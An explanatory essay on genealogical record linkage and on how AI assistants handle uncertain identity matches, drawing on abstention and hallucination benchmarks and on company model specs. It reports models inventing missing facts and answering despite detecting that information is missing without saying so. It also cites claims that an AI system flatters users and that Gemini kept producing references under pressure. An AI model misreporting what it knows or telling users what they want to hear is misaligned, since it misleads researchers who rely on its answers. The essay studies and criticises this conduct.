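A statistician's main complaint about the Genealogical Proof Standard is that it gives no error rate, so nobody can tell from it how often a "proved" relationship turns out to be false. The standard also relies on judgement. The Board for Certification of Genealogists' *BCG New Application Rubrics*, which examiners use to grade candidates, distinguishes an analysis that recognises all the relevant evidence from one that overlooks "some" or "much" of it. Two examiners could disagree about which word applies.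 The Hagenbuchs reversed their answer to their own question in the course of writing one article, using largely the same records.

Genealogists can answer that a written argument lets other people find mistakes. Andrew Hagenbuch corrected Henry's birth date by tracing each date to its source, and a probability of 0.9 attached to "1736" would not have shown him where to look. Genealogists can add that error rates are measured on large groups whose correct matches are already known. We can learn little about one man in Württemberg from the rates that Bailey and colleagues measured for boys in Ohio and North Carolina.

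Genealogists, for their part, complain that match probabilities leave out any evidence outside the compared fields. A program that compared Andreas's baptism with the passenger list would find only his name in common. The case for linking them depends on a third record, the marriage entry. Part of the evidence against 1711 is that Enoch made other mistakes, and few programs have a field for an informant's reliability.

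In principle, the method can treat such evidence as extra fields. Suppose that 5% of fathers in the district were called Hans Michael, and that a marriage entry names the father correctly 95% of the time. The match on the father's name then has a ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19. A researcher could improve the 5% estimate by counting names in the registers, but couldn't do the same for the reliability of family memory or the meaning of a silence in a will. The researcher would have to estimate those ratios by judgement, though stating them as numbers would let others dispute them.

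The statistical and genealogical approaches agree on several points despite their different vocabulary. Both warn against counting the same evidence twice, which is why FamilySearch tells researchers to look for records made "by different entities, for different purposes, at different times". Both also require a search for rival candidates and allow a case to stay open. If two men named Thomas Hale fit the records equally well, a statistician would give each a probability of 0.49 and a genealogist would call neither proved.

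A genealogist may fairly dismiss the objection that "something else could have happened" at each link, since otherwise nobody could prove anything about the past. But a statistician would carry the doubt at each link forward, because small doubts add up over a lineage.

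## Can current models tell when the evidence does not settle an identity?

If two men called Thomas Hale fit the records equally well, an assistant should leave the question open. The closest test of whether language models do this uses very different records. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked five models whether pairs of names from sources on the Mongol world belonged to one person or two. Their benchmark, MHER, is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and it lets a model answer "ambiguous".

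Family historians know that names alone may not show whether two records refer to the same person, and Mongol names are an extreme case. One ruler may appear in Chinese characters in one source and in an alphabet in another, and the two forms may hardly resemble each other. Two people also share the name Oghul Qaimish, and only their dates, relatives and political setting distinguish them.

### How MHER works

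Chen and Zhang chose 84 people whose identities scholars regard as settled, and made 396 pairs of names from them. In half the pairs, both names belong to the same person. They used 80 pairs to prepare the test and 316 for the test itself, and no person appears in both groups.

For each pair, a model receives the two names with their languages and scripts. It divides 100% between "same", "different" and "ambiguous", and its answer is the option with the highest share. Every pair has a known answer, so the accuracy score counts "ambiguous" as wrong, even when the names alone are not enough to decide.

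For 108 of the test pairs, the models also answered a version with a short description beside each name, giving details such as dates, offices, relatives and places. Chen and Zhang based each description on a source linked to that form of the name. When both names belonged to one person, the two descriptions had to rest on independent evidence. No description could say that the two names belonged to the same person or give the person's other names.

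Chen and Zhang discarded an earlier version that reused one description for different names of the same person, because a model could have recognised a match from the repeated text.

They tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Terra, Luna and Sol), Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model that they ran locally. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. These are the results for the 108 pairs:

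| Model | Names only: abstained | Names only: right | Descriptions only: right | Names and descriptions: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 32% | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 6% | 81% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 5% | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80% | 20% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 75% | 94% | 88% |

### Names without sources

GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 96% of the full set of 316 pairs, and all 13 of its definite answers were right. Luna and Gemini were also right every time they answered, and Terra was right in 111 of 115 cases. Qwen never abstained and was right 67% of the time.

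Qwen scored 67% on accuracy and Sol scored 4%. But a family historian should prefer Sol, because a false link is worse for them than a missed one.

Sol had some reason to be cautious, because the names held little information. A program that measured how similar the names were scored 65%, where a coin toss would score 50%. The commercial models' few correct answers may also come partly from memory of figures such as Mongol rulers, which would not help with a weaver from 1851. Luna did better on well-known people, though the link with fame was weaker or absent in the other models.

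Five of the 108 pairs consisted of different people with identical names. From the names alone, the five models got none of these right in 25 attempts. "Ambiguous" is the best answer when identical names are the only evidence, although Chen and Zhang describe this result as failure by all the models. Luna, Sol and Gemini made no wrong identifications from names, so their 15 responses must all have been abstentions. Qwen never abstained, so it must have merged all five pairs. Given the descriptions, the models got 24 out of 25 right, and Sol abstained on the other.

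### Names with sources

When the four commercial models had both names and descriptions, they answered correctly in 430 of 432 responses and abstained in the other two. Their earlier abstentions therefore came from a lack of evidence rather than from habit.

Qwen recognised all 54 true matches but also wrongly linked 13 of the 54 pairs of different people, so about one in five of its "same" answers was wrong. In an ordinary search the share would probably be higher, because most candidates are the wrong person. If a researcher asked about ten candidates, one of them correct, and Qwen made false links at the same rate, it would produce about two false links for every true one. That estimate may be too pessimistic, since Chen and Zhang deliberately favoured pairs of different people who were easy to confuse.

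The names themselves seem to have caused errors, since Qwen had classified ten of those 13 pairs correctly when given only the descriptions. The fall in its overall accuracy, from 94% to 88%, could be chance (p = 0.09), but the errors were all in the same direction. In six of them, Qwen's explanation called one name an alias or transliteration of the other without support. In four, the explanation mentioned a conflict in the two people's dates, roles, places or families, but Qwen still answered "same".

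The commercial models' near-perfect scores call for some caution too. A model that makes no false links in 54 attempts could still make them about 5% of the time. The descriptions were also fairly easy to compare. A program that only measured how similar they were in meaning scored 86%, nearly as high as Qwen.

### Descriptions of the wrong people

Chen and Zhang also gave the models descriptions that belonged to other people, shuffled in three different ways, and said in the instructions that the descriptions were mismatched. The sensible response was to ignore the descriptions and rely on the names alone. With only names to go on, the commercial models had usually abstained.

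The GPT-5.6 models abstained on most of the pairs: Sol on 93% to 96%, Terra on 81% to 85% and Luna on 78% to 88%. Gemini abstained on only 3% to 6%, although it had abstained on 80% when it had no descriptions. Its accuracy was 49% to 50%, about what random guessing would achieve.

Gemini may have compared the descriptions anyway and answered "different" because they described different lives. Half of the pairs were different people, so answering this way would be right about half the time. Whatever the cause, text that Gemini had been told to disregard made it answer far more often. Qwen again never abstained and was right 57% to 64% of the time.

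This condition doesn't show whether a model can detect a mismatch by itself, because the instructions disclosed it. In family history nobody gives that warning, because a researcher who pastes in the cousin's baptism believes it belongs to Thomas Garside.

### The cases that experts leave open

MHER has a separate set of ten pairs whose identity scholars have not settled. All five models answered "ambiguous" on all ten. But the instructions said that the identification was unresolved and that the model need not choose, so this result shows only that the models can abstain when told that a case is open.

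Chen and Zhang also left out descriptions for the ten pairs because the scholarly notes on these cases discussed the uncertainty and would have given away the answer.

MHER therefore has no pair for which a model received relevant but inadequate documents without being told they were inadequate. Genealogists face that situation all the time. The 108 pairs with descriptions are those for which Chen and Zhang could find good evidence for both names, and they warn that archives often hold much less. They haven't yet released the data or the exact prompts, so other researchers can't check the descriptions or rerun the test.

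### Questions with a missing fact

Other benchmarks test whether models notice missing information, though not in genealogy. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. Some of these rest on a false premise, some are about things nobody knows, and some leave out a fact that the answer depends on. To make the last kind, the researchers deleted the information before the final question in science and mathematics problems.

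The sets also contain answerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that this prevents a model from scoring well by always abstaining.

Models did almost perfectly on one set of questions about things nobody knows, but almost never abstained on a set of medical cases that lacked details about the patient. The medical cases are closer to record linkage, where an answer exists but the available information may not be enough to determine it. An assistant could therefore be good at admitting that historians don't know where Genghis Khan is buried, and still choose one of two candidates as Thomas Garside's father.

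Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning with their base models, and found that abstention was an average of 24% lower in the reasoning models. The reasoning models often made up the missing information. Their reasoning sometimes included doubts that did not appear in their final answers.

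These models were from 2024 and early 2025. Another language model graded their responses and agreed with human graders on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little. But the broad pattern has continued in later work. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions.

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models detect that information is missing but answer anyway. Commercial and open models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information, although they did well on complete ones. The researchers then trained two open models on such questions and used a language model to read their reasoning. One, a version of Qwen3, recognised that information was missing in 77.8% of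 cases but abstained in only 63.6%. In at least 14% of cases it identified the problem and answered anyway, much as the smaller Qwen3 did in four of its false merges.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have some internal signal of whether a problem can be solved but fail to act on it by abstaining. Part of the problem is therefore that these models don't report the gaps they detect, so a user who reads only the final answer would not learn of them.

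One likely reason models abstained so readily on Mongol names and so rarely here is that MHER offered "ambiguous" as one of three possible answers. An ordinary question about a sum or a patient seems to call for a solution, so the model has to object unprompted. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this. When they added standing instructions describing when a model should not answer, abstention rose without many more needless refusals. They doubt that such instructions improve a model's reasoning about uncertainty, but users can benefit from them even if they don't.

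The difference may also come from the questions. *EARS* (2026) warns that questions researchers have altered to make them unanswerable may not resemble the ones people really ask. Deleting a sentence leaves an obvious gap, but a census entry for a man with a common name has no such gap and is inadequate evidence only because other men fit it too.

### Guessing from memory

In the cases so far, the models had evidence to judge, but an assistant that answers a question about an ancestor from memory has no records. Some of the newest models guess freely in that situation.

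*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall in areas that include business, law, health and the humanities. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

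Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives guessing rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a higher rate of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong, because it leaves out the questions that the model got right. The firm also publishes accuracy and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), and from these it is possible to work out roughly how each model's responses divide:

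| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, 46. Fable 5.1 answers far more questions correctly, so someone might reasonably prefer it for general knowledge. But neither model is likely to have retained facts about an obscure weaver, so Fable 5.1's wider knowledge would be of little use to his descendants, and it would still tend to guess. If these rates carried over, a hundred questions about him would produce about 69 false answers from Fable 5.1 and 4 from Argon.

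These rates may not carry over exactly to family history, which the benchmark doesn't cover. A model might abstain more often on a completely unfamiliar name than on a fact it half remembers. The rates also measure only recall, so they don't show how a model behaves when it can search a catalogue.

GPT-5.6 Sol took both tests, and was very cautious when judging whether two names matched but very incautious when supplying a fact. It abstained on 96% of the Mongol name pairs, while Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its guessing rate at 92% on an earlier version of the recall questions. The two percentages have different bases, since the first covers every pair and the second covers only the questions that Sol failed. Someone who sees the model decline to link two census entries therefore has little reason to trust its next answer about a marriage date.

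Newer models aren't reliably more cautious. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51% in September, down from its predecessor's 92%, but the rate rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. Carbon is more accurate than Argon but also guesses more.

### Does stated confidence mean anything?

Chen and Zhang also scored the models' probabilities. When given names and descriptions, the commercial models put an average of 97% to 99% on the right answer and were right 99% to 100% of the time, so their confidence matched their accuracy well.

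But almost all of these answers were confident and correct, so they don't show whether the models are calibrated at 60% or 80% confidence. A genealogist working from a common surname and an approximate age needs to know whether they are.

When the descriptions belonged to other people, Gemini's confidence became badly misleading. Chen and Zhang use a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared gaps between probability and outcome for all three answers, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). A model that always split its probability evenly between "same" and "different" would score 0.5. Gemini scored about 0.85, roughly what a model would score if it always gave its answer a 92% probability and was right half the time. Anyone who had checked Gemini's calibration only on good evidence would have concluded that its percentages were trustworthy.

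Averages can hide confident false merges. When Qwen saw names as well as descriptions, the average probability it assigned to the right answer rose from 73% to 79%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.164 to 0.202 because it was confident in some false merges.

The models wrote all these percentages on request, and they are not the probabilities that a model computes internally as it chooses each word. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which confidence stated this way was a limited guide to accuracy and did not transfer well to new kinds of question. They also cite work in which the right prompt produced better-calibrated estimates from larger models and further training improved stated confidence. An assistant's percentages may therefore help rank two candidates, but there is little basis for multiplying them along a lineage as if they were measured match probabilities.

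### Records that contradict each other

Two records may disagree because they describe different people or because one of them is wrong. The Hagenbuchs had to decide which explanation fitted the birth dates of 1711 and 1715. MHER mostly tests the first possibility. Its descriptions are summaries that the researchers wrote from scholarly evidence, so they probably contain fewer errors than a census. A model could do well on MHER by treating any serious discrepancy as a sign of two people. On real records, the same model would mistake one man for two whenever a clerk got his age wrong. Chen and Zhang list conflicting testimony among the conditions that future tests should include.

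Conflict between a document and a model's memory is a different problem. The small open models that Abbas and colleagues tested usually repeated a false date planted in the text, which a model can do without judging whether the text is reliable. This behaviour is right if the document is a will and the memory is a guess, but dangerous if the document is a copied online family tree.

When two documents disagree, an assistant also has to identify the cause of the doubt. *EARS* cites a benchmark, ConfuseBench, on which language models struggled to do this. The cause determines what a researcher should do next. If a burial register remains unsearched, more research may settle the question, but if two cousins fit every surviving record, the honest answer may be to name both.

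## How should an assistant report a probable match, a conflict or a gap?

Some models in the abstention tests detected that a fact was missing but did not mention it in their answers. A fixed reporting practice makes such omissions easier to spot. If every answer has a place for rival candidates, readers can see when it is empty and ask why.

### What to report, and why

The assistant should state identity, kinship and provenance claims separately. "Thomas Garside, son of Robert, left his house to James" combines all three, and a reader who doubts it can't tell which document to check. It is safer to write that the register lists Robert as the father of a baby called Thomas, that the baby is probably the weaver, and that the weaver probably made the will. If the cousin's baptism record turns up, only the second statement needs to change.

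The report should name every serious candidate and include "none of these" as a possibility. Thomas Hale's best match fell from 0.96 to 0.49 when a second man appeared, so readers will find it hard to judge an answer that names one man without knowing whether anyone looked for others.

The assistant should report the evidence against a match beside the evidence for it. It should also point out which evidence fails to separate the candidates. If two candidates are both called Thomas Hale, the surname helps to exclude everyone else in the county but gives no reason to prefer either man.

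Each detail needs a label for how the assistant got it:

- *Opened* means that the assistant read the record or page during this piece of work.
- *Recalled* means that the detail came from the model's memory, so it is a lead to check and should carry no citation.
- *Inferred* means that the assistant concluded it from other details, which it should list.

The software should use its own log of retrieved pages to apply the "opened" label, because a model can attach a citation to text it generated from memory.

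Hedging does not make it acceptable for an assistant to give an archive reference from memory. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives a similar example about an MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a program computes from a piece of text. If a user asks for the hash of "gremlin", OpenAI wants the model to admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can compute it. A made-up hash breaks this guidance even with "I believe" in front of it. An archive reference also has to be exact. A birth year of "about 1819" can be roughly right, but a reference with one wrong digit leads to another man's will.

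The assistant should list its searches, including those that found nothing. "I searched the 1870 census" doesn't give the user enough detail. The assistant should name the index, spellings, area and age range it used, and say if it read only the first page of results. A user who sees that it searched for "Hale" but not "Hail" can then try the other spelling.

The assistant should then suggest a record that could settle the matter and explain what each possible result would mean. It should choose a record that would probably differ depending on which candidate is right. Finding both Thomas Hales again in the 1880 census, for example, would not help identify the right one.

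For a lineage, the assistant should report the weakest link as well as the whole line. The line with seven links at 0.98 and one at 0.55 has a 0.48 probability of being right throughout. If the weak link is the fifth, the first four have a 0.92 probability of all being right, and adding the fifth lowers this to 0.51. Reporting only the 0.48 would make the recent ancestors look as doubtful as the distant ones. The assistant could instead write, "The first four links are well supported. The fifth is based on a name and an approximate age, and every more distant ancestor depends on it."

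### A sample report on Thomas Hale

Suppose that Thomas was 24 in 1860, and that two men in the 1870 census fit him equally well. With some invented details added, a report to his descendant might read:

> I can't tell which of two men in the 1870 census is your Thomas Hale, and it's possible that neither is. One is a carpenter in Milton township with a wife called Ellen, and the other is an unmarried farmhand in Dover township. Both have the right name, age and birthplace, and I found nothing that counts against either man or favours one over the other. In 1860 Thomas was an unmarried labourer, so he could have become either of them. He lived then with John and Sarah Hale, who may be his parents, but that census doesn't give relationships. I opened the images of all three census entries and searched the 1870 index for men aged 31 to 37 named Hale, Hail, Hall or Ale, in this county only.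 I haven't searched other counties, burials or army records. I'd look for the carpenter's marriage record next, though I don't know whether the marriage register survives. If the record names John and Sarah as his parents, he is very probably your Thomas. If it names another couple, the farmhand becomes more likely, provided that John and Sarah were Thomas's parents.

The opening sentence answers the question, and a user in a hurry could read only the first and last paragraphs. OpenAI recommends summarizing the side effects of a model's actions first and providing a fuller audit trail on request. The same arrangement would suit a long list of searches.

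Here is a confident answer based on the same records:

> By 1870 Thomas Hale had moved to Milton township, where he worked as a carpenter and lived with his wife, Ellen.

This answer contains no fabrication, since the census does list the carpenter and Ellen, but it will be wrong about half the time. Its fault is that it leaves out the other man, so a user who checks the entry will find it exactly as described and may feel reassured.

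An assistant could avoid that error with a vague answer:

> Many people shared the same name in the nineteenth century, and records can be incomplete. Thomas may appear in later censuses. A professional genealogist could help you explore the possibilities.

All of this is true, but it would be true of almost anyone. The assistant has opened the two entries and told the user about neither. OpenAI treats a similar answer as a violation. In its example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another when neither has confirmed a reason. Replying that it is "hard to say" fails. A good reply gives the reported and possible reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, also lists "wishy-washy" responses and unnecessary caveats among the faults of an overcautious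 assistant.

### Wording for conflicts and gaps

When two sources conflict, the assistant should give both versions, the possible explanations and its own preference, if it has one. For Andreas Hagenbuch's birth date, it could write:

> A church register records the birth of an Andreas Hagenbuch on 15 March 1715. An 1884 family history gives the immigrant's birth date as 19 April 1711. Either the register describes another Andreas, or the family history is wrong. I favour 1715 because a 1737 marriage entry connects the child in the register to the immigrant. Finding a second Andreas of about the same age would weaken the case.

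The assistant should not blend conflicting dates. No source supports the compromise "born about 1713", and the range "born between 1711 and 1715" is also unsupported if the choice is between two particular days.

Gaps need different wording because they call for different action. The following examples could apply to the search for Sarah, the enslaved girl whom the 1860 census did not name, with the details of the archive invented:

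| Situation | Wording |
|---|---|
| Nobody has searched the record | "I found no estate inventory online. The courthouse may have one that isn't in any index, and I can't search its shelves." |
| The record is lost | "The county archive's guide, which I opened, reports that a fire destroyed the inventories for these years. A deed or mortgage might name the same people." |
| Nobody recorded the person's name | "The 1860 census lists a girl of 8 without a name. She could be Sarah, but further searching in that census won't tell us." |

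The assistant can describe the archive as lost only if it has a source for the fire. Otherwise it should write that it doesn't know whether the inventory survives.

Unreadable handwriting leaves a smaller gap, and the assistant should mark it exactly where it occurs, for example by writing "The surname begins with H, and I can't read the rest." In OpenAI's example, a user shares a blurred photograph of a pill bottle, and the model should explain that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine. OpenAI marks down both a flat refusal and a guess that the pills look like ibuprofen.

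In every case, "I found nothing" should come with the name of the place searched.

### Numbers or words?

People read words such as "probably" very differently. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), by the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent, describes a 1951 intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent meant a probability of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

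Defining probability terms doesn't fully prevent readers from misunderstanding them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from its reports. Their estimates tended to be less extreme than the IPCC intended, but came closer when the sentence included the numerical range next to the words.

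Hedges from an AI system affect readers too, though the wording matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. These hedges reduced their reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

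A long explanation can weaken the effect of a hedge. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated how often models' answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when they were no more accurate. A long, well-organised report on the wrong Thomas Hale could be persuasive for the same reason, so the assistant should begin by stating that the question is open. None of these experiments tested family historians.

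In its 2025 document, OpenAI tells its models to express doubt in ordinary language and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. This is a sensible default for most questions, including most genealogical ones. If a chatbot calls a match "87% likely" without calculating it, it has no basis for choosing 87 over 75. The percentage is false precision because it looks like a measurement but no calibrated linkage model produced it.

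A percentage is worth reporting when the assistant has calculated it from stated error rates and name frequencies, has considered all the candidates together, and has some evidence that the method is calibrated. Even then, the inputs may be uncertain. The sample report left out percentages for this reason, as the Hale figures show:

| Assumptions | Each man | Neither man |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original calculation | 49% | 2% |
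| Only a 30% chance, before comparison, that Thomas is in the file | 45% | 10% |
| Most local Hales were born in the same county | 47% | 6% |
| Both changes together | 38% | 24% |

The two men remain tied after every change, so the assistant can report the tie firmly. The chance that neither is Thomas rises twelvefold, so quoting it as "2%" would mislead. If the user asks for numbers, the assistant should give a range and state the assumptions behind it.

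An assistant that reports confidence in words instead of numbers still needs to be calibrated. If it defines "probable" as 70% to 90% and then calls a link probable, it is making a numerical claim. When it has no tested figures, it can still compare candidates and give a reason the reader can check, such as "The carpenter fits better, because his wife has the name in the family Bible."

### Storing a link so that someone can undo it

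A careful report does little good if the user copies one name into a family tree and leaves out the rest of the report. When a program merges two people, it commonly puts their spouses, addresses and children into one profile. If the link turns out to be false, somebody has to work out which details came from which person.

The remedy is to store a separate person, sometimes called a *persona*, for each record, and to store each identity claim as a link between personas. Thomas Hale would have one persona for 1860 and two for 1870. The file would hold two possible links, each with its evidence, author and date, and a note that at most one can be true. Removing a link would leave all three personas intact.

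Genealogy software can already store parts of this. Most programs exchange trees in a format called GEDCOM, which FamilySearch maintains. It has three relevant fields:

- QUAY rates the evidence in a citation from 0 (unreliable or estimated) to 3 (direct and primary).
- STAT can mark a child's link to a family as challenged, disproven or proven.
- ALIA connects two entries that may describe the same person.

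QUAY is the easiest tag to misuse. A clear baptism entry may deserve a 3 as evidence of a baby's parents, and it keeps that 3 even if someone attaches it to the wrong man. STAT suits kinship claims and ALIA suits identity claims, but ALIA has no standard place for a probability.

GEDCOM X, a newer format from FamilySearch, comes closer to what an assistant needs. It lets the assistant mark a person as extracted from a single source, cite that person as evidence for a fuller profile, and give a conclusion high, medium or low confidence. These three levels still can't show that two links exclude each other. Programs also differ in which fields they import, so the assistant should repeat the doubt in a plain note, such as "Unproved: another Thomas Hale fits equally well."

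An assistant with access to the user's tree should propose links and leave the merging to the user. Under OpenAI's document, a model should ask for confirmation before going beyond what the request clearly implies. For example, a user who asks where Thomas lived in 1870 hasn't implied that the assistant may add a wife to his entry in the tree.

### Leads, hypotheses and the stakes

The assistant should state each doubt once, next to the claim it affects, and put the best lead near the top. Too much caution could easily bury that lead. A warning at the end of every paragraph teaches people to skip warnings and makes it harder for them to find where to look next.

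Researchers also need guesses. Collier suspected Prince Edwards from family stories before he had the DNA evidence, and that suspicion helped him choose whose descendants to compare. An assistant can offer guesses freely if it labels them and gives a way to test them: "Hypothesis: Thomas learned carpentry from a neighbour and moved to Milton with him. If so, the neighbour may appear there in 1870." Here the assistant has not invented a record, and the user can disprove the guess in an afternoon.

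OpenAI's general advice to omit uncertain details that aren't essential to the answer fits genealogy imperfectly. It works for a casual question, but in genealogy a barely legible middle initial may be the only thing that distinguishes two cousins. The assistant should keep the initial and mark it as doubtful if it comes from a record the assistant opened, but leaving it out is better if the model merely recalled it.

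How much evidence is enough depends on what the user will do with the link. Let L be the harm from accepting a false link and G the loss from leaving out a true one. Accepting the link then has the lower expected cost when its match probability is above L / (L + G). With some illustrative values:

| Use of the link | L : G | Accept above |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which register to read next | 1 : 9 | 10% |
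| Adding a tentative link to a private tree | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Publishing it in a shared tree | 9 : 1 | 90% |
| Relying on it in an inheritance claim | 99 : 1 | 99% |

At 49%, each Thomas Hale is well worth investigating but isn't probable enough even for the private tree. The lone Thomas, at 96%, could go into a shared tree but not an inheritance claim. If an inheritance depends on a line of eight links, the 99% threshold applies to the whole line, so each link would need a probability of nearly 99.9%.

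Checking an assistant's confidence against known links stops being useful at figures like 99%. Even a well-calibrated assistant would get only one in a hundred of these claims wrong, so the test would need many hundreds of known links. For an inheritance claim, a written proof that another person can check is more useful than an untested 99%. Courts and passport offices also set their own rules of evidence.

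Labels and thresholds leave other problems too. A user may copy the name and drop the label, or build a private tree and publish it years later. A 10% threshold produces many false leads. That is fine when the user can check them online in a few minutes, but less so when an archivist has to search the shelves for each one. The assistant should count the archivist's time as part of L.

### When the user wants a famous ancestor

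Some users want a particular answer. Church News' *Researchers provide genealogists and members guidelines for responsible AI use* (2026) reports a warning from James Tanner, who chairs the Family History Guide Association. At a March 2026 panel on AI in genealogy, he said that an AI system with no more checkable facts to offer "just simply starts trying to please people".

OpenAI's rule against flattery is that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to tell even the white lies that many people regard as kind. So if a user's grandmother always claimed descent from a *Mayflower* passenger, the assistant might reply:

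> I can trace your line back to Samuel in 1790, but I found nothing that connects him to a *Mayflower* family. Your grandmother's story gives us a surname to look for, but it doesn't show who Samuel's parents were. The story is worth recording, with her name and the date if you know it.

If the user asks it to try harder, the assistant can search more widely or look for other spellings, but the second request is not new evidence and shouldn't raise any probability. Gemini continued to produce references when Lyn James kept asking.

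A diligent search for a famous ancestor has its own danger. Suppose the assistant tries twenty lines that don't reach the *Mayflower*, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to do so through a false link. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false success is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The assistant should therefore report how many lines it tried, and ask more of a link that turned up only after many failures.

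An assistant can't stop a user from asking other chatbots until one agrees. A user may also legitimately want a story about an imaginary *Mayflower* ancestor, and OpenAI doesn't forbid invention in fiction, where nobody reasonably expects the truth. If the assistant lays the story out as a pedigree, it should write "fiction" in the pedigree itself, because the file won't include a label that appears only in the conversation.

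### The coalition's principles and the companies' rules

Genealogists have their own rules for using AI, which the Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy drew up during 2024 after an ethics panel at RootsTech, a large family history conference, according to Broderick (2026) in *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogy*. In the United States, the National Genealogical Society adopted them in May 2025. The coalition's *Guiding Principles for Responsible AI in Genealogy* (2025) covers accuracy, disclosure, privacy, education and compliance with laws and contracts.

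The coalition mostly addresses people, while the companies address their models, so the documents divide the work differently:

| | Coalition | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Researchers, societies and supporting companies | The model | The model |
| Uncertainty | No rule on how to word it | Express it when it would or should affect what the user does | Convey neither more nor less confidence than the model has |
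| Invention | Check AI content against other records and acknowledge credible sources | Don't mislead; make sure factual claims are correct | Sincerely assert only what the model believes to be true |

Anthropic's wording leaves a gap for lineages, because a model could "believe" a marriage date that it recalled wrongly and state it sincerely. The family-history definition of fabrication is stricter and covers any date that isn't in a source the assistant consulted. Under the coalition's rule, the error would come to light only if the user checks the date. A beginner who doesn't know where marriage registers are kept needs the assistant to show which sources it opened.

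OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The sample report on Thomas Hale doesn't fit easily into this list because it describes the evidence correctly but doesn't settle on one man. A grader who classed it as "no answer" would rank it below a hedged guess that happened to pick the right Hale. In record linkage, a statement that two candidates remain should count as a right answer when the records don't rule out either one.

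OpenAI has revised its Model Spec twice since the summer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) states that the August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both changes are relevant to questions such as "Where is Francis Beaton's will?", which assumes that he left one. In October the company reorganised the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The October update also removed much of the detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the versions similar in philosophy and practice. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and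 so teach little about hard cases.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and neither company claims that its models always comply. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals.

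### Claims about living people

A false link to a dead weaver misleads his descendants, but a false claim that a living man has an unknown daughter can damage two families within a day, and adding "possibly" does little to prevent that. The assistant should treat anyone born in the past 110 years as living unless it has opened a source that records the death. It should not name a living person's spouse, parent or child from memory or because names are similar. Anthropic's constitution lists making defamatory claims about real people among the things Claude should not help with.

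Even a true finding can do harm, and a higher probability threshold doesn't prevent that. MacEntee, in a guide on the genealogy company MyHeritage's website, gives the example of a secret adoption and advises researchers to consider whether to share such a discovery widely. The assistant should leave living people out of any report meant for a shared tree, and share sensitive findings only with the people they concern.

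Users can expose relatives through the data they upload. On the RootsTech panel, Katherine Borges of the International Society of Genetic Genealogy warned against uploading living people's data and lists of DNA matches, because "there's no way to call it back". Steve Little, who runs the National Genealogical Society's AI programme, suggested first finding out how long a company keeps data and how it will use it. An assistant can help by asking only for the details it needs, which wouldn't include anything about the user's cousins if the task is to compare two census entries from the 1800s.

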